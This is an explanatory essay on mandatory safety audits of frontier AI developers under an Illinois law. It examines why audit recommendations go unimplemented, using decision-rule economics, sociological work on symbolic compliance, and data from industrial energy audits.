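# Mandatory safety audits of AI developers and the recommendations that go unimplemented

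## What a safety audit is and how a recommendation becomes a change

A safety audit is a structured check of an organisation against a stated standard, done by someone outside the team being examined. Governments require such audits of factories, banks, large energy users and online platforms, mostly because outsiders cannot see how well an organisation controls the dangers it creates. The auditor reads records, interviews staff, inspects equipment and writes a report. A *finding* is something the auditor considers wrong, missing or weak, a *recommendation* is advice on what to do about it, and *remediation* is the work that corrects it.

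Auditors can seldom order the organizations they audit to fix problems. The US Government Accountability Office, for example, audits federal agencies for Congress but cannot make them adopt its recommendations (GAO, 2014). By 2014, agencies and Congress had implemented 79% of the roughly 1,820 recommendations it had made over four years. Some of the remaining 21% were probably still being implemented, and some may have been poor advice. The justified recommendations that were never carried out make up the *implementation shortfall*.

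In 2026 Illinois extended compulsory audits to large *frontier developers* through its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, which the Act defines as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is large if its revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes audits of this kind, instead counts a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best, regardless of computing power. A company that reached the frontier with unusually little computing would meet this definition but not the Illinois one.

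A *safety framework* is a developer's own published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. In Illinois, a severe risk is roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The framework must cover, among other things, the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards that apply at those thresholds, and the security of the model's weights (its learned numerical parameters). The developer therefore writes much of the standard that the auditor will check it against.

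### Auditing a company and testing a model

*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, found that the terms "auditing", "evaluation", "red-teaming" (adversarial testing) and "assurance" are often used interchangeably in AI. The most important distinction here is between an audit of a company's compliance and a test of a model's capabilities.

In a capability test, someone gives the model tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and records how often it succeeds. A compliance audit instead judges the company's conduct against what its rules required. The auditor checks, for example, whether staff ran the tests they had promised, whether a named executive signed off the release and whether the security team restricted access to the weights. The Illinois auditor has to report whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any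 material deviations, assess internal controls and give any recommendations for improving compliance.

A company may skip half its own procedures and still release a harmless model. It may also follow its framework exactly and release a dangerous one because it set the danger threshold too high. In the second case, an auditor who checks only compliance would have little to report.

Buck, who writes on the forum LessWrong and works at Redwood, an AI safety research group, draws a similar line between generating facts and analysing evidence. Dangerous-capability tests by the UK's AI Security Institute or by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, generate facts, while METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic models analyses evidence. Buck finds it odd that widely cited papers, including *Frontier AI Auditing*, treat the two as one activity, since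 they seem to need different skills. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to do both, because risk depends on how software, hardware and governance interact, and a model can do harm without reaching an outside customer. Both points seem right to an extent, since an overall judgement needs both kinds of evidence but one organisation need not produce all of it. The distinction also affects how recommendations are carried out. Engineers can often address a bad test result by changing the model or its filters, while managers usually have to change how the company works to address a compliance finding.

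Full audits are still rare in AI. Brundage and colleagues wrote that, as of December 2025, frontier AI auditing as they define it did not yet exist. However, they placed METR's review of the Anthropic report among the first audits at the lowest of their four assurance levels.

### From the law to the effect

Bogen noticed that nearly all the goals people set for AI assessments assume that the assessment will somehow lead institutions to reduce the risks it finds, and that people disagree dramatically about how. This process is easier to examine as a series of steps. For example, an invented developer's framework might promise that no more than 30 named employees can copy its model weights.

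1. The law orders an audit. The developer must hire an independent auditor every year.
2. The audit takes place. The auditor reads the access logs and interviews the security team.
3. The auditor finds a problem: 140 accounts have the right to copy the weights.
4. The auditor recommends a measure. Copying rights should expire after 90 days unless a manager renews them.
5. Management decides. It can accept the advice, refuse it, choose another remedy or put off the answer.
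6. Staff carry out the measure. Engineers write the expiry rule and switch it on.
7. The measure works. The number of accounts falls to 30 and stays there, and the weights become harder to steal.

The quality of the third and fourth steps affects everything after them. GAO's auditors build a finding from the gap between how things should be and how they are, the cause of the gap, and its effect. In the example, the gap is 110 accounts, the cause is that nobody withdraws rights when people change teams, and the effect is that a thief has 140 accounts to try instead of 30. An auditor who recommended only deleting the surplus accounts would close the gap for a few months but leave the cause in place. In an older guide on follow-up, GAO warns that advice which misses the basic cause may not achieve its purpose even if the agency follows it.

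Agreement, the fifth step, is easy to give. The Australian National Audit Office cannot compel departments either, yet it reports that they have agreed, sometimes with qualifications, to over 98% of its recommendations since 2011. Some systems therefore set deadlines for the later steps. The Mercatus Center describes the rules for US inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies. The agency head must reach a decision on each recommendation within six months of the report and finish the work within twelve. The recommendation closes only when the inspector general is satisfied that the agency has fully carried out the corrective action.

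The process can fail at three main points. Sometimes no audit takes place, because the company ignores the duty, cannot find a competent auditor or falls just under the legal threshold. Perhaps more often, the auditor reports and the company does not carry out the recommendation. Sometimes the company carries it out only on paper, writing the policy and filing the certificate without reducing the danger. In the example, engineers might switch on the expiry rule while managers renew every request without reading it.

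Government records contain milder versions of that last failure. By 2025 the US Bureau of Indian Education had addressed 28 of 38 GAO recommendations on its schools, including some on safety hazards, but GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report 2025* (2026) still called for further action on the underlying problems. In a more recent series of audits, ANAO advised that the head of an organisation needs both a system for tracking recommendations and assurance that the underlying risks are being addressed.

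Losses at the three places multiply. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 90% of the companies required to have an audit do so, that they carry out 70% of the recommendations, and that 80% of the measures work. The audits then deliver 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about half, of the possible benefit, before allowing for problems the auditors missed. A fairly high implementation rate can therefore go with a modest gain in safety.

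### How to measure implementation, and how the figure misleads

The *implementation rate* is the share of recommendations that an organisation has carried out by a stated date:

implementation rate = recommendations carried out by the date ÷ recommendations issued

Each term in that fraction can be defined in more than one way. In a hypothetical case, an auditor gives a company 100 recommendations, 20 major and 80 minor. After one year the company has carried out 35 (2 major, 33 minor) and says it plans to do another 40. After two years it has carried out 50 (5 major, 45 minor) and plans 22 more. After four years it has carried out 60 (8 major, 52 minor), plans another 4, and has quietly dropped 11 that it had planned. If a major recommendation is worth five points and a minor one is worth one, the full list is worth 20 × 5 + 80 = 180 points.

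| Way of counting | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried out, all equal | 35% | 50% | 60% |
| Carried out, major ones count five times | 24% | 39% | 51% |
| Carried out or planned, all equal | 75% | 72% | 64% |

The same company's implementation rate can be anywhere from 24% to 75%, depending on how it is calculated. Weighting the recommendations lowers the rate because the company carried out the easy ones first. Counting planned changes as completed raises it, most of all in the early years, but this version of the rate then falls as plans lapse, even while the company makes progress.

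The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) used to report the share of its recommendations implemented after four years. In fiscal 2025 it switched to five years, and its published rate rose from 70% to 77%. GAO disclosed the change and its reasons. Its historical data put the average at 70% after four years and 74% after five, so the longer window alone accounts for about four of the seven points. Age matters even more when one figure combines recommendations from different years. GAO found that, as of October 2008, the Defense Department had implemented 62% of the 2,726 recommendations GAO had made to it in fiscal years 2001 to 2007. Most of those from 2001 had been implemented, while most of those from 2007 were still open.

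An implementation rate can include plans. *Follow Up*, a Wichita State University page on the energy assessments that the university makes for factories, describes a survey about one year after each visit. The survey counts any recommendation that the plant intends to implement within two years of the report, and the university gives a rate of about 50%. Some of those measures may only have been planned when the plant answered. A change of label can also make progress look greater than it was. Accounting Times reported that the Australian Treasury told the government in January 2019 that 12 of a taskforce's 80 recommendations had been "completed", and in September that 53 had been "actioned". A reader who took the two words as equivalent would have concluded that 41 more recommendations were completed in eight months.

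The implementation rate also depends on whether partial work counts. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* (2026) reports that Congress and agencies had fully or partly addressed 77% of items on overlap and duplication among federal programmes, and had fully addressed 72%. Differences in importance are harder to quantify. GAO labels some recommendations as priorities and writes to the heads of departments about them, but its headline rate gives every recommendation equal weight.

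An implementation rate also depends on which recommendations are counted. A table from ITAC, a US programme of energy assessments for manufacturers, lists 709 recommendations of one type and an implementation rate of 42.6%, which is 272 out of the 639 whose outcome the programme knows. The true rate is between 38%, if factories implemented none of the other 70, and 48%, if they implemented all of them. In the Defense Department's case, leaving out the recommendations that were still open would raise the rate from 62% to 85%.

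Reported implementation rates also depend on who decides that a recommendation has been implemented. ANAO reviewed 28 of its own recommendations in two departments. It judged 18 adequately implemented, 7 partly and 2 inadequately, and one no longer applied. The departments' own records listed all nine that fell short as complete. One of the departments, Agriculture, had relied on programme managers to certify their own work. The sample is small, and ANAO was judging compliance with its own advice, but an error of that size would be enough to make a rate of two-thirds look nearly perfect.

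Even an accurate implementation rate doesn't measure the shortfall, because some recommendations should be refused. Suppose 10 of the 40 recommendations that the invented company had not carried out after four years were mistaken or out of date. The shortfall would then be 30 out of 90 justified recommendations, and a rate of 100% would have been a bad result. Published labels rarely give enough detail for this calculation. For example, GAO closed 286 of its Defense Department recommendations as "not implemented", a category that covers both advice the department did not intend to follow and advice that circumstances had made invalid.

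The question for AI is whether developers will fail to carry out a substantial part of their auditors' justified safety recommendations, as organisations in other fields have, and whether the measures they do carry out will reduce the risk. The first statutory audits of frontier developers are due from 2028, under the Illinois law. California and New York also have frontier AI laws, but neither requires independent audits, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's briefing *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Nobody can yet calculate an implementation rate for statutory audits of frontier developers, so any answer has to be inferred from other industries, the text of the laws, and how developers have responded to outside advice so far.

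## Theories of why recommendations are left undone

Organisations as different as schools and defence departments fail to carry out recommendations, so some of the causes probably have little to do with any one industry. Economists look for the causes in the costs and benefits to the firm. Sociologists have paid more attention to a firm's need to look respectable to outsiders, which it can often satisfy without changing much. Both explanations can be combined in a single decision rule.

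### The decision rule

Take a firm that is considering a single recommendation. It carries the recommendation out if

private benefit + expected penalty + reputational gain > cost + hidden cost

The firm discounts all future amounts at its *hurdle rate*, the minimum yearly return it demands before it funds a project.

The private benefit is what the measure saves or earns the firm, for example through lower fuel bills. The expected penalty is the fine for doing nothing multiplied by the chance that a regulator would impose it. The reputational gain is the customers, goodwill or recruits the firm wins because other people see that it acted. The firm weighs these against the cost and the hidden cost. The cost is the price in the auditor's report. The hidden cost is everything the auditor left out, such as the hours managers spend on the change or the output a factory loses while a production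 line is stopped.

If the benefits arrive in equal amounts every year for *n* years, the net value of the measure to the firm is

net value = (b + q × F + g) × A − C − H, where A = [1 − (1 + r)^−n] ÷ r

Here b is the yearly private benefit, q the yearly chance of a fine, F the size of the fine, g the yearly reputational gain, C the cost, H the hidden cost and r the hurdle rate. A is the value today of $1 a year for n years, discounted at r. The firm acts if the net value is above zero.

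Few managers work this out for every item in an audit report, but the rule is still useful because it shows which quantities would have to change for a firm to decide differently.

### A measure that costs $100,000

Suppose an energy auditor recommends a measure that costs $100,000 and saves $40,000 a year for ten years. The measure has no hidden costs, the firm won't be fined for ignoring it, and nobody outside will notice. At a hurdle rate of 10%, the annuity factor A is 6.14, so the savings are worth about $246,000 today and the net value is about $146,000. At a hurdle rate of 50%, A is 1.97, so the savings are worth about $79,000 and the net value is about −$21,000.

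| Hurdle rate | Savings over ten years, valued today | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $246,000 | +$146,000 |
| 20% | $168,000 | +$68,000 |
| 30% | $124,000 | +$24,000 |
| 40% | $97,000 | −$3,000 |
| 50% | $79,000 | −$21,000 |

The measure breaks even at a hurdle rate of about 38.5%. That return is far higher than a bank account pays, but a firm with a higher hurdle rate can reject the measure without miscalculating. Some firms use a simpler test and fund only projects that repay their cost within, say, two years, which would rule out this measure because it takes two and a half. For a ten-year measure, the two-year test is equivalent to a hurdle rate of about 49%, though managers who use it may not realize this. Researchers usually have to infer real hurdle rates from the projects that firms accept and reject.

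A high hurdle rate most reduces the present value of benefits that arrive late. A dollar saved in the tenth year is worth 39 cents today at a 10% rate and less than 2 cents at 50%. Many safety measures bring their benefits late or at an unknown date, so a high rate reduces their value more than that of energy measures.

A fine can reverse the decision. At a hurdle rate of 50%, the measure would have to be worth about $10,900 more a year to break even. If the firm faced a 5% chance each year of being fined for ignoring the advice, the fine would have to be about $218,000 to close that gap. At a 1% chance, it would have to be about $1.1 million. A law with large fines and few inspectors may therefore put less pressure on a firm than its maximum penalty suggests.

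### Information, financing and incentives

Each kind of barrier affects a different part of the rule.

An *information barrier* exists when a firm does not know about a measure, does not believe the estimate of its benefit, or would have to spend a lot to find out. The firm then uses too low a value of b or treats the search as a hidden cost. An audit should lower this barrier because the auditor does the searching. If ignorance were the only problem, firms would carry out nearly all sound recommendations, so those left undone mostly face some other obstacle, though a plant manager may also distrust an auditor who spent one day on site.

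A *financing barrier* exists when a firm knows a measure would be profitable but cannot or will not fund it. A bank may refuse a small manufacturer a loan. A large company's head office may give each plant a fixed budget, so the plant chooses a measure with a 60% return over one with a 38% return. Both cases appear in the formula as a high hurdle rate.

An *incentive barrier* exists when whoever decides on a measure receives too little of the benefit. The standard example is a *split incentive*, where one party pays for a measure and another gains from it. Suppose a landlord would pay the $100,000 and the tenants would save the $40,000 a year. If the landlord can raise the rent by $10,000 a year, the measure is worth about −$39,000 to the landlord even at a hurdle rate of 10%, although it would be worth +$146,000 to an owner who occupied the building. Split incentives also occur inside firms.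 A maintenance manager may have to buy new equipment from one budget while the savings on electricity go to another.

Other writers classify barriers differently. A typical classification in *Barriers to energy efficiency*, a set of international case studies, divides them into principal-agent barriers, information and transaction costs, externality costs, and "other". A principal-agent barrier arises when one party acts for another whose interests differ, and an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on outsiders. Both are incentive barriers in the sense used here, because the decision-maker's gain is smaller than the total gain. A shortage of capital would presumably belong under "other".

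The same work points out that economic theory counts few barriers as market failures, which are cases where the market leaves undone something worth doing once all costs and benefits are included. A firm that requires a 50% return on investments because its business may close in three years faces a barrier, but its refusal to invest may make sense for society as well as for the firm. The work also counts a policy as efficient only if its benefits exceed the cost of the intervention. A law that secures measures worth $20,000 to society but costs $30,000 to enforce makes society poorer.

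The right remedy depends on why a recommendation was left undone. Low-interest loans help a firm that lacks capital, but not a landlord who could already afford the measure. Fines and publicity address incentives. A law that requires audits and nothing more directly addresses a lack of information, and it affects incentives only if a regulator, customer or journalist uses the report.

### Compliance on paper

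A firm can also choose *symbolic compliance*, a cheaper option in which it adopts the outward form of a recommended measure without the change in daily work that would make the measure effective.

Meyer and Rowan (1977) gave the classic explanation in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They separated an organisation's formal structure (its departments, job titles, written policies and programmes) from what its staff do day to day. They argued that many organisations adopt formal structure because laws, professions and public opinion treat it as proper, and that this brings legitimacy and resources whether or not it helps the work. Earlier theorists had assumed that organisations build formal structure because it coordinates the work well.

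Official rules are general but the work is particular, so staff who followed every rule closely would often get less done. Organisations resolve this by *decoupling*, which means keeping the formal structure for outsiders to see while letting staff manage the work informally. Because an inspector might discover the gap between the formal structure and the actual work, Meyer and Rowan expected such organisations to minimise inspection or turn it into a ceremony. They added that outsiders often cooperate, since boards, accreditation bodies and government agencies tend to accept credentials at face value.

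Meyer and Rowan expected the problem to be worst where outsiders cannot easily judge the product. A customer can tell whether a bolt fits, but the work of schools, government offices and research and development units is hard to appraise, so people judge these organizations by whether they have the right procedures. In one of Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals treat patients rather than cure them. The equivalent in a safety audit would be a company that reports how many employees completed a course but has no figure for accidents.

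They also considered more open ways of handling the conflict, such as refusing outside demands, admitting that the formal structure does not suit the work, or promising reform. Promising reform resembles agreeing to a recommendation and setting the deadline two years away. They thought this only a partial solution, because an organisation that promises a proper structure later concedes that its present one is wrong, which decoupling avoids.

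Decoupling need not involve fraud. In Meyer and Rowan's account, people inside a decoupled organisation often work hard to make things turn out well. The two sociologists took no position on whether such organisations do more harm than good. They argued from examples, many from schools and hospitals, and did not estimate how common decoupling is.

The decision rule can show when a firm would choose compliance on paper over the real measure. Suppose that, for the $100,000 measure, being seen to act now brings the firm a further $15,000 a year in avoided fines and goodwill. Suppose also that the firm could instead spend $10,000 on an energy policy that saves no energy but that the auditor would accept as compliance.

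| | Net value at a 10% hurdle rate | Net value at a 50% hurdle rate |
|---|---|---|
| Install the measure | +$238,000 | +$8,000 |
| Write the policy only | +$82,000 | +$19,000 |

The firm with the 10% hurdle rate installs the measure. For the other firm, outside pressure has turned the real measure from a loss into a small gain, but the policy document is still worth more. Doubling the pressure would add the same amount to the value of both options, so the firm would still choose the document. The ranking changes only if the real measure becomes cheaper or more useful to the firm, or if the auditor can tell the two apart. Many safety measures save the firm nothing. At any hurdle rate, such a measure is worth less to the firm than a policy document unless somebody checks that the measure works.

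In *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (1990), Lauren Edelman traced changes in personnel practices in 52 organisations. She found that the civil rights mandates of the 1960s made arbitrary treatment of staff look illegitimate, and she used this to explain why formal due process spread at work. According to Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, her 1992 article argued that the Civil Rights Act forbade discrimination without clearly defining it, which left employers to work out what the law meant and to measure their own compliance.

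Edelman's book *Working Law* describes how employers used that freedom. Frank Dobbin, a Harvard sociologist, reviewed it in *The Sorry State of Civil Rights* (2018). Employers set up grievance procedures for harassment, and their lawyers cited them in court. Judges at first mentioned the procedures occasionally, then treated them as relevant but not as a full defence, and in two 1998 decisions the Supreme Court accepted them as a defence. Edelman calls this *legal endogeneity*, meaning that the organisations under a law shape what the law comes to require. Dobbin writes that a company can promote men at twice the rate of women and still satisfy a court if it has diversity training and keeps annual performance ratings.

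Edelman argues that human resources managers and diversity experts helped to spread these measures by exaggerating the legal risk so that executives would buy their programmes. Dobbin sees a similar pattern after the Enron accounting scandal, when Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and companies paid consultants for ethics codes too generic to have much force.

Dobbin calls Edelman's evidence overwhelming. It includes court decisions over many years, a survey of employers and interviews with managers. He also concedes that symbolic measures sometimes do promote opportunity. One important difference from safety audits is that a judge hears a civil rights complaint after the event, while an auditor can check every year. But both kinds of law contain terms that someone has to interpret. An employer had to decide what "discrimination" meant, and an Illinois auditor will have to decide what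 "substantially complied" means, against a framework that the developer wrote.

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, extended the argument to auditing itself in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*. The book describes the rapid growth of audits in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, in medicine, teaching, technology and the environment as well as accounts, and traces it to political demands for accountability and control. If a government orders audits mainly to show that somebody is in control, the audits can serve that purpose even when little changes afterwards.

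Auditors also find records easier to check than work, which gives firms a reason to produce good records. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), Power responded to critics of his thesis with a model in which the audit trail, the set of records that lets an auditor retrace what happened, itself helps shape the organisation. This could help or harm safety. If managers at the invented developer with 140 accounts able to copy its model weights had to write down a reason each time they renewed an account, they might paste in the same sentence 140 times. Some might also find that they had no reason to give, and let the account lapse.

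### When the firm pays its auditor

In many schemes the firm chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who writes a harsh report may lose the client.

Suppose an auditor expects $1.5 million in future fees from one client, and an honest but harsh report would halve the chance of keeping that client. The harsh report would then cost the auditor an expected $750,000. A soft report carries some risk of exposure, which would cost the auditor $10 million in other business. The soft report is more profitable if that risk is 5%, an expected loss of $500,000, but not if it is 10%, an expected loss of $1 million. A *back-check*, in which a second auditor independently repeats a sample of the first one's work, raises the risk of exposure. Another remedy, which economists have tested in an experiment, is to have someone other than the audited firm choose and pay the auditor.

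An auditor can raise the implementation rate by leaving out recommendations the company is likely to resist. Section one's hypothetical company received 100 recommendations and had carried out 60 after four years, leaving 12 of the 20 major ones undone. If the auditor had predicted which 12 those would be and left them out, the company would have carried out 60 of 88, or 68%, while making the same changes. Comparing auditors by implementation rate can therefore favor those who recommend less.

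Letting a firm choose its auditor has some merit, however, because managers may speak more frankly to an auditor they picked and take the advice more seriously. This matters most for recommendations that depend on the firm's goodwill, since a regulator cannot easily check whether managers are trying.

### When refusal is correct

Some economists and many managers would question the assumption in the examples so far that the auditor's advice is sound. They would argue that a firm knows its own business better than an outside auditor does, and that much unimplemented advice was not worth implementing.

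Small errors in an estimate can add up to a wrong recommendation. Suppose installing the $100,000 measure stops production for a few days, at a cost of $50,000. The measure saves $30,000 a year instead of $40,000, and maintenance takes $8,000 of that. At a hurdle rate of 10%, the net value falls from +$146,000 to about −$15,000. An auditor who spent a short time on site could easily make all of these errors.

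Meyer and Rowan's work, which sociologists use to explain empty compliance, also supports this objection. They observed that general rules often fit particular cases badly. A government-prescribed curriculum may be wrong for a particular class, and safety inspectors may cause intolerable delays. An organisation that quietly ignores such a rule might be protecting its work from bad advice. If it did everything the auditor asked, it could become worse at its job without becoming any safer.

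Refusals are hard to study from outside because good and bad ones look alike. A firm with a 50% hurdle rate and no hidden costs rejects a measure with a 38% return on paper, and so does a firm with a 10% hurdle rate and $150,000 of hidden costs.

Other evidence can distinguish these explanations. If hidden costs are the main reason, firms that act should often save less than they expected, and firms that refuse should be able to name the cost the auditor missed. If incentives are the main reason, firms should refuse less often when fines or publicity increase, even though the measures and their costs stay the same. An *implement-or-explain duty*, which requires a firm to carry out each recommendation or give written reasons for not doing so, provides some of this evidence and allows sensible refusals. However, firms could learn which reasons nobody questions and treat the explanations as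 paperwork.

In the sense that matters for the implementation shortfall, a recommendation is justified if its benefits to everyone exceed its cost and hidden cost at a discount rate that is reasonable for society. The firm, however, counts benefits to outsiders only to the extent that they affect its fines or reputation. The two tests often give the same result for energy measures, because the firm pays the fuel bill, but they can give very different results when a measure prevents harm to strangers.

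### Predictions for frontier developers

The main reason to expect AI developers to leave recommendations undone is that they may bear only part of the damage a safeguard would prevent. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $5 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster by one in a thousand. On average it prevents $10 million of damage a year, so society should want it. But the developer might bear only a tenth of the damage, because a court may be unable to trace the harm to the model or the company may go bankrupt before paying. The safeguard is then worth $1 million a year to the developer, and expected penalties and reputational gain would have to exceed $4 million a year to make up the difference. If a developer that refused had a 20% chance of a fine each year, the fine alone would have to exceed $20 million, which is one reason the maximum fines in the new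 laws matter.

Financing is unlikely to be the obstacle to a typical safety measure in AI, because the Illinois audit duty falls only on developers with large revenues. Computing power and expert time are harder to get than money, and release dates are hard to move. Suppose a developer's audits call for 100 weeks of work by security engineers, and the team has 40 weeks to spare this year. At least 60 weeks of work will wait, even if every item would pass the rule on its own. The plant with a fixed budget had the same problem, except that its limit was money instead of engineers' time.

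Recommendations that delay a release can cost a developer far more than the auditor estimates. Suppose an auditor recommends two more weeks of testing before each release, at an estimated cost of $500,000, and a new model would earn $5 million a day. The delay postpones $70 million of revenue. Even if nine tenths of that arrives later, the developer loses $7 million, or 14 times the auditor's estimate. It may lose more if customers move to a rival. Advice about AI may also go out of date faster than advice about boilers, since a measure specific to one model has to pay for itself before the developer replaces that model.

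Developers may also comply only on paper. Meyer and Rowan named research and development units among the organisations whose output is hard to appraise, and the output here is the absence of a rare disaster. An auditor would learn very little from a year without one. An auditor can also confirm that a developer has a framework, a committee and a signed approval for each release without learning whether the model is safe. Capability tests reduce this problem somewhat because they measure something in the model itself.

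There are also good reasons to expect a better result than in other industries. Some measures also benefit the developer. Model weights are among its most valuable property, and the controls that keep them from terrorists also keep them from competitors. There are few developers, so a regulator or a journalist can follow each one, which is impossible with thousands of factories. The developers' staff, customers and investors read the same news. Some developers have also invited outside review when no law required it, as Anthropic did with METR's review of its sabotage report.

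A mandatory scheme may suit a developer that wants to be careful. Delay hurts a developer largely because its rivals do not delay, so a rule that slows them all equally does each of them less harm. An annual audit gives only part of this protection, because each auditor writes recommendations for one company. A developer that follows expensive advice has no assurance that its competitors received the same advice.

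The small number of developers also has drawbacks. An auditor with five possible clients has much more to lose if one leaves than an auditor with five hundred. Legal endogeneity may also happen faster, because a practice that three developers share is close to an industry standard, which auditors may come to accept as what the law requires. Close attention raises the reputational gain only if outsiders find out which recommendations a developer left undone. If the details stay confidential, a developer can gain most of the goodwill just by having an audit.

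The rule predicts that implementation rates will differ between kinds of recommendation, but it does not give a single rate for AI because nobody knows the sizes of these terms.

| Recommendation | Who gains most | Main cost to the developer | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict who can copy the model weights | The developer, then outsiders | Engineers' time, some inconvenience for researchers | Mostly carried out |
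| Document tests and approvals better | Outsiders, and the developer's reputation | Staff time | Carried out, sometimes only on paper |
| Test for longer before release | Outsiders | Delay and computing power | Often postponed or carried out in part |
| Stop a release at a lower level of danger | Outsiders | Products that the developer cannot sell | Often declined |

An auditor who checks only compliance might never make the last recommendation, and then no implementation rate would show the loss.

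If these predictions are right, a developer could report a high overall implementation rate, mostly from security fixes and documents, while leaving undone many of the recommendations that protect people outside the company. The predictions would be wrong if developers carried out recommendations that delay releases about as often as those that protect their own property. That would suggest that reputation, or the convictions of the people in charge, matters more in AI than the rule implies.

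## Records and surveys from energy audits

An energy auditor visits a factory or office, works out where the energy goes, and lists possible changes with the cost and yearly saving of each. The firm that pays for a change also gets the lower bill, so under the decision rule firms should carry out most energy recommendations, and a larger share of them than of recommendations that mainly protect people outside the firm.

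Researchers can study whether recommendations are carried out more easily for energy audits than for most other audits, because governments have run or required energy audits for decades and the auditors' figures show how profitable each measure looked at the time. In one American programme, the auditors phoned each factory months later to ask what it had done. The factories had turned down nearly half of the measures, although the average recommendation would have repaid its cost in under 16 months.

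### The legal duty to have an audit

Article 8 of the EU's 2012 Energy Efficiency Directive required every member state to set up energy audits for large enterprises. An enterprise counted as large if it had at least 250 employees, or both a turnover above €50 million and a balance sheet above €43 million. The first audits were due by December 2015, and firms had to repeat them at least every four years. Some governments outside the EU have similar laws. New York City, for example, requires audits from the owners of large buildings.

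The UK introduced its Energy Savings Opportunity Scheme (ESOS) in 2014 to apply Article 8, and kept it after leaving the EU. An ESOS audit covers buildings, industrial processes and transport. The auditor has to recommend every cost-effective measure and give the costs and benefits of each. Firms can instead use a certificate under ISO 50001, the international standard for energy management systems. For the first two four-year phases, the rules did not require firms to carry out any recommendation or publish a plan.

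This design follows from the government's view of the problem. According to *The Energy Savings Opportunity Scheme Regulations 2014* (2025), a review by the UK's Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ), businesses lack information on how to use less energy and do not look for it. In the terms of the decision rule, ESOS removes an information barrier but leaves the financing and incentive barriers in place.

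### What American factories did with free advice

The most detailed records come from the US ITAC programme, formerly called the Industrial Assessment Centers. Its teams of engineering professors and students have visited small and medium-sized manufacturers free of charge since 1976. Participation is voluntary. Around 2000, a plant could apply if it had sales below $100 million, fewer than 500 employees on site, yearly energy bills between $100,000 and $2 million, and no professional staff able to do the assessment.

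The team reads the plant's energy bills, interviews its managers, tours the site, takes measurements and sends a report. Usually six to nine months later, it phones the managers and asks which projects they have carried out and why they did not carry out the others.

Anderson and Newell (2004), in *Information programs for technology adoption*, analysed the records for 1981 to 2000. They excluded about 35% of the energy projects, mostly because the outcome was unknown or the figures looked unreliable, which left 38,920 projects at 9,034 plants. The average project would cost $7,400 and save $5,600 a year. Plants adopted 53% of the projects.

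Plants tended to choose the more profitable projects. By the auditors' estimates, the adopted projects cost $103 million and saved $100 million a year, while the rejected ones would have cost $186 million and saved $117 million a year. Together, the rejected projects would have repaid their cost in about 19 months. If they lasted ten years, they would have returned about 62% a year, which few other investments offer.

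The 53% is probably somewhat too high, because it includes projects that managers had not finished but said they would definitely carry out within a year of the phone call. Comments in the records also show that some plants did only part of a project, such as replacing half of the lights. The rate is 45% when measured as a share of the energy that the recommendations would have saved. About one in five plants adopted all of their recommendations in the sample, and about one in five adopted none.

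The adoption rate varied with the type of project.

| Type of project | Projects | Average cost | Average payback | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motors, air compressors | 13,783 | $5,300 | 1.2 years | 60% |
| Ovens, furnaces, boilers | 2,358 | $5,100 | 1.0 years | 56% |
| Lighting, ventilation, building fabric | 14,208 | $6,200 | 1.5 years | 51% |
| Maintenance, scheduling, automation | 1,471 | $2,600 | 0.9 years | 50% |
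| Steam, heat recovery, cooling | 6,790 | $9,000 | 1.2 years | 44% |
| Electrical power supply | 155 | $287,100 | 1.8 years | 30% |

Plants rejected half of the maintenance and scheduling projects, even though these were the cheapest and had the fastest payback. Anderson and Newell suggest that these projects may have large costs that the auditors did not measure, such as a temporary plant shutdown. These unmeasured costs are the hidden cost H in the decision rule, and they probably matter most for recommendations that change how people work.

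Most plants received several recommendations, so the two economists could compare the projects a plant accepted with those it refused. A plant's general attitude to energy cannot explain why it accepted some and refused others. A 10% longer payback period or a 10% higher cost each lowered the chance of adoption by about 0.8 percentage points, while 10% higher savings raised it by only about 0.6. Managers therefore seem to give more weight to a measure's cost than to its savings.

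One possible reason firms respond more to a project's price than to its energy savings is that managers know what a new motor costs today but have to guess future energy prices. They may also give less attention to running costs. Budget rules could matter too, because surveys show that projects of $10,000 or more often need approval from a capital budget, while a plant can fund smaller ones from its maintenance budget. A subsidy that lowers the price might therefore persuade more firms than an energy tax that raises the savings by the same proportion.

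Cost and savings only partly explained which projects plants accepted. Plants refused about a third of the projects that would have paid for themselves almost immediately, and accepted about a third of those that would have taken nine years to do so.

### The hurdle rates behind the refusals

Anderson and Newell estimated hurdle rates from the longest payback period that each plant would accept. For example, a plant might adopt recommendations with paybacks of 0.4, 0.9 and 1.5 years and reject those with paybacks of 1.1 and 3 years. Its estimated threshold would be 1.3 years, halfway between the shortest payback it rejected and the longest it accepted. For a measure that lasts ten years, this corresponds to a hurdle rate of about 77%.

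Across 5,263 plants that adopted some projects and refused others, the average payback threshold was 1.4 years and the median was 1.2. For measures that last ten years, these thresholds correspond to hurdle rates of about 70% and 80%. About 79% of the plants had a threshold below two years, so they would have refused the $100,000 measure in the previous section, which has a payback period of two and a half years.

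These results match what managers say. In an earlier follow-up survey of audited plants, which the two economists cite, 85% of firms called paybacks of more than two years financially unattractive, and the median limit was between 12 and 18 months. In industry round tables, participants usually gave a limit of two years, although larger companies sometimes accepted three. Surveys about investments of all kinds find the same short limits, so they are probably a general business habit that has little to do with energy.

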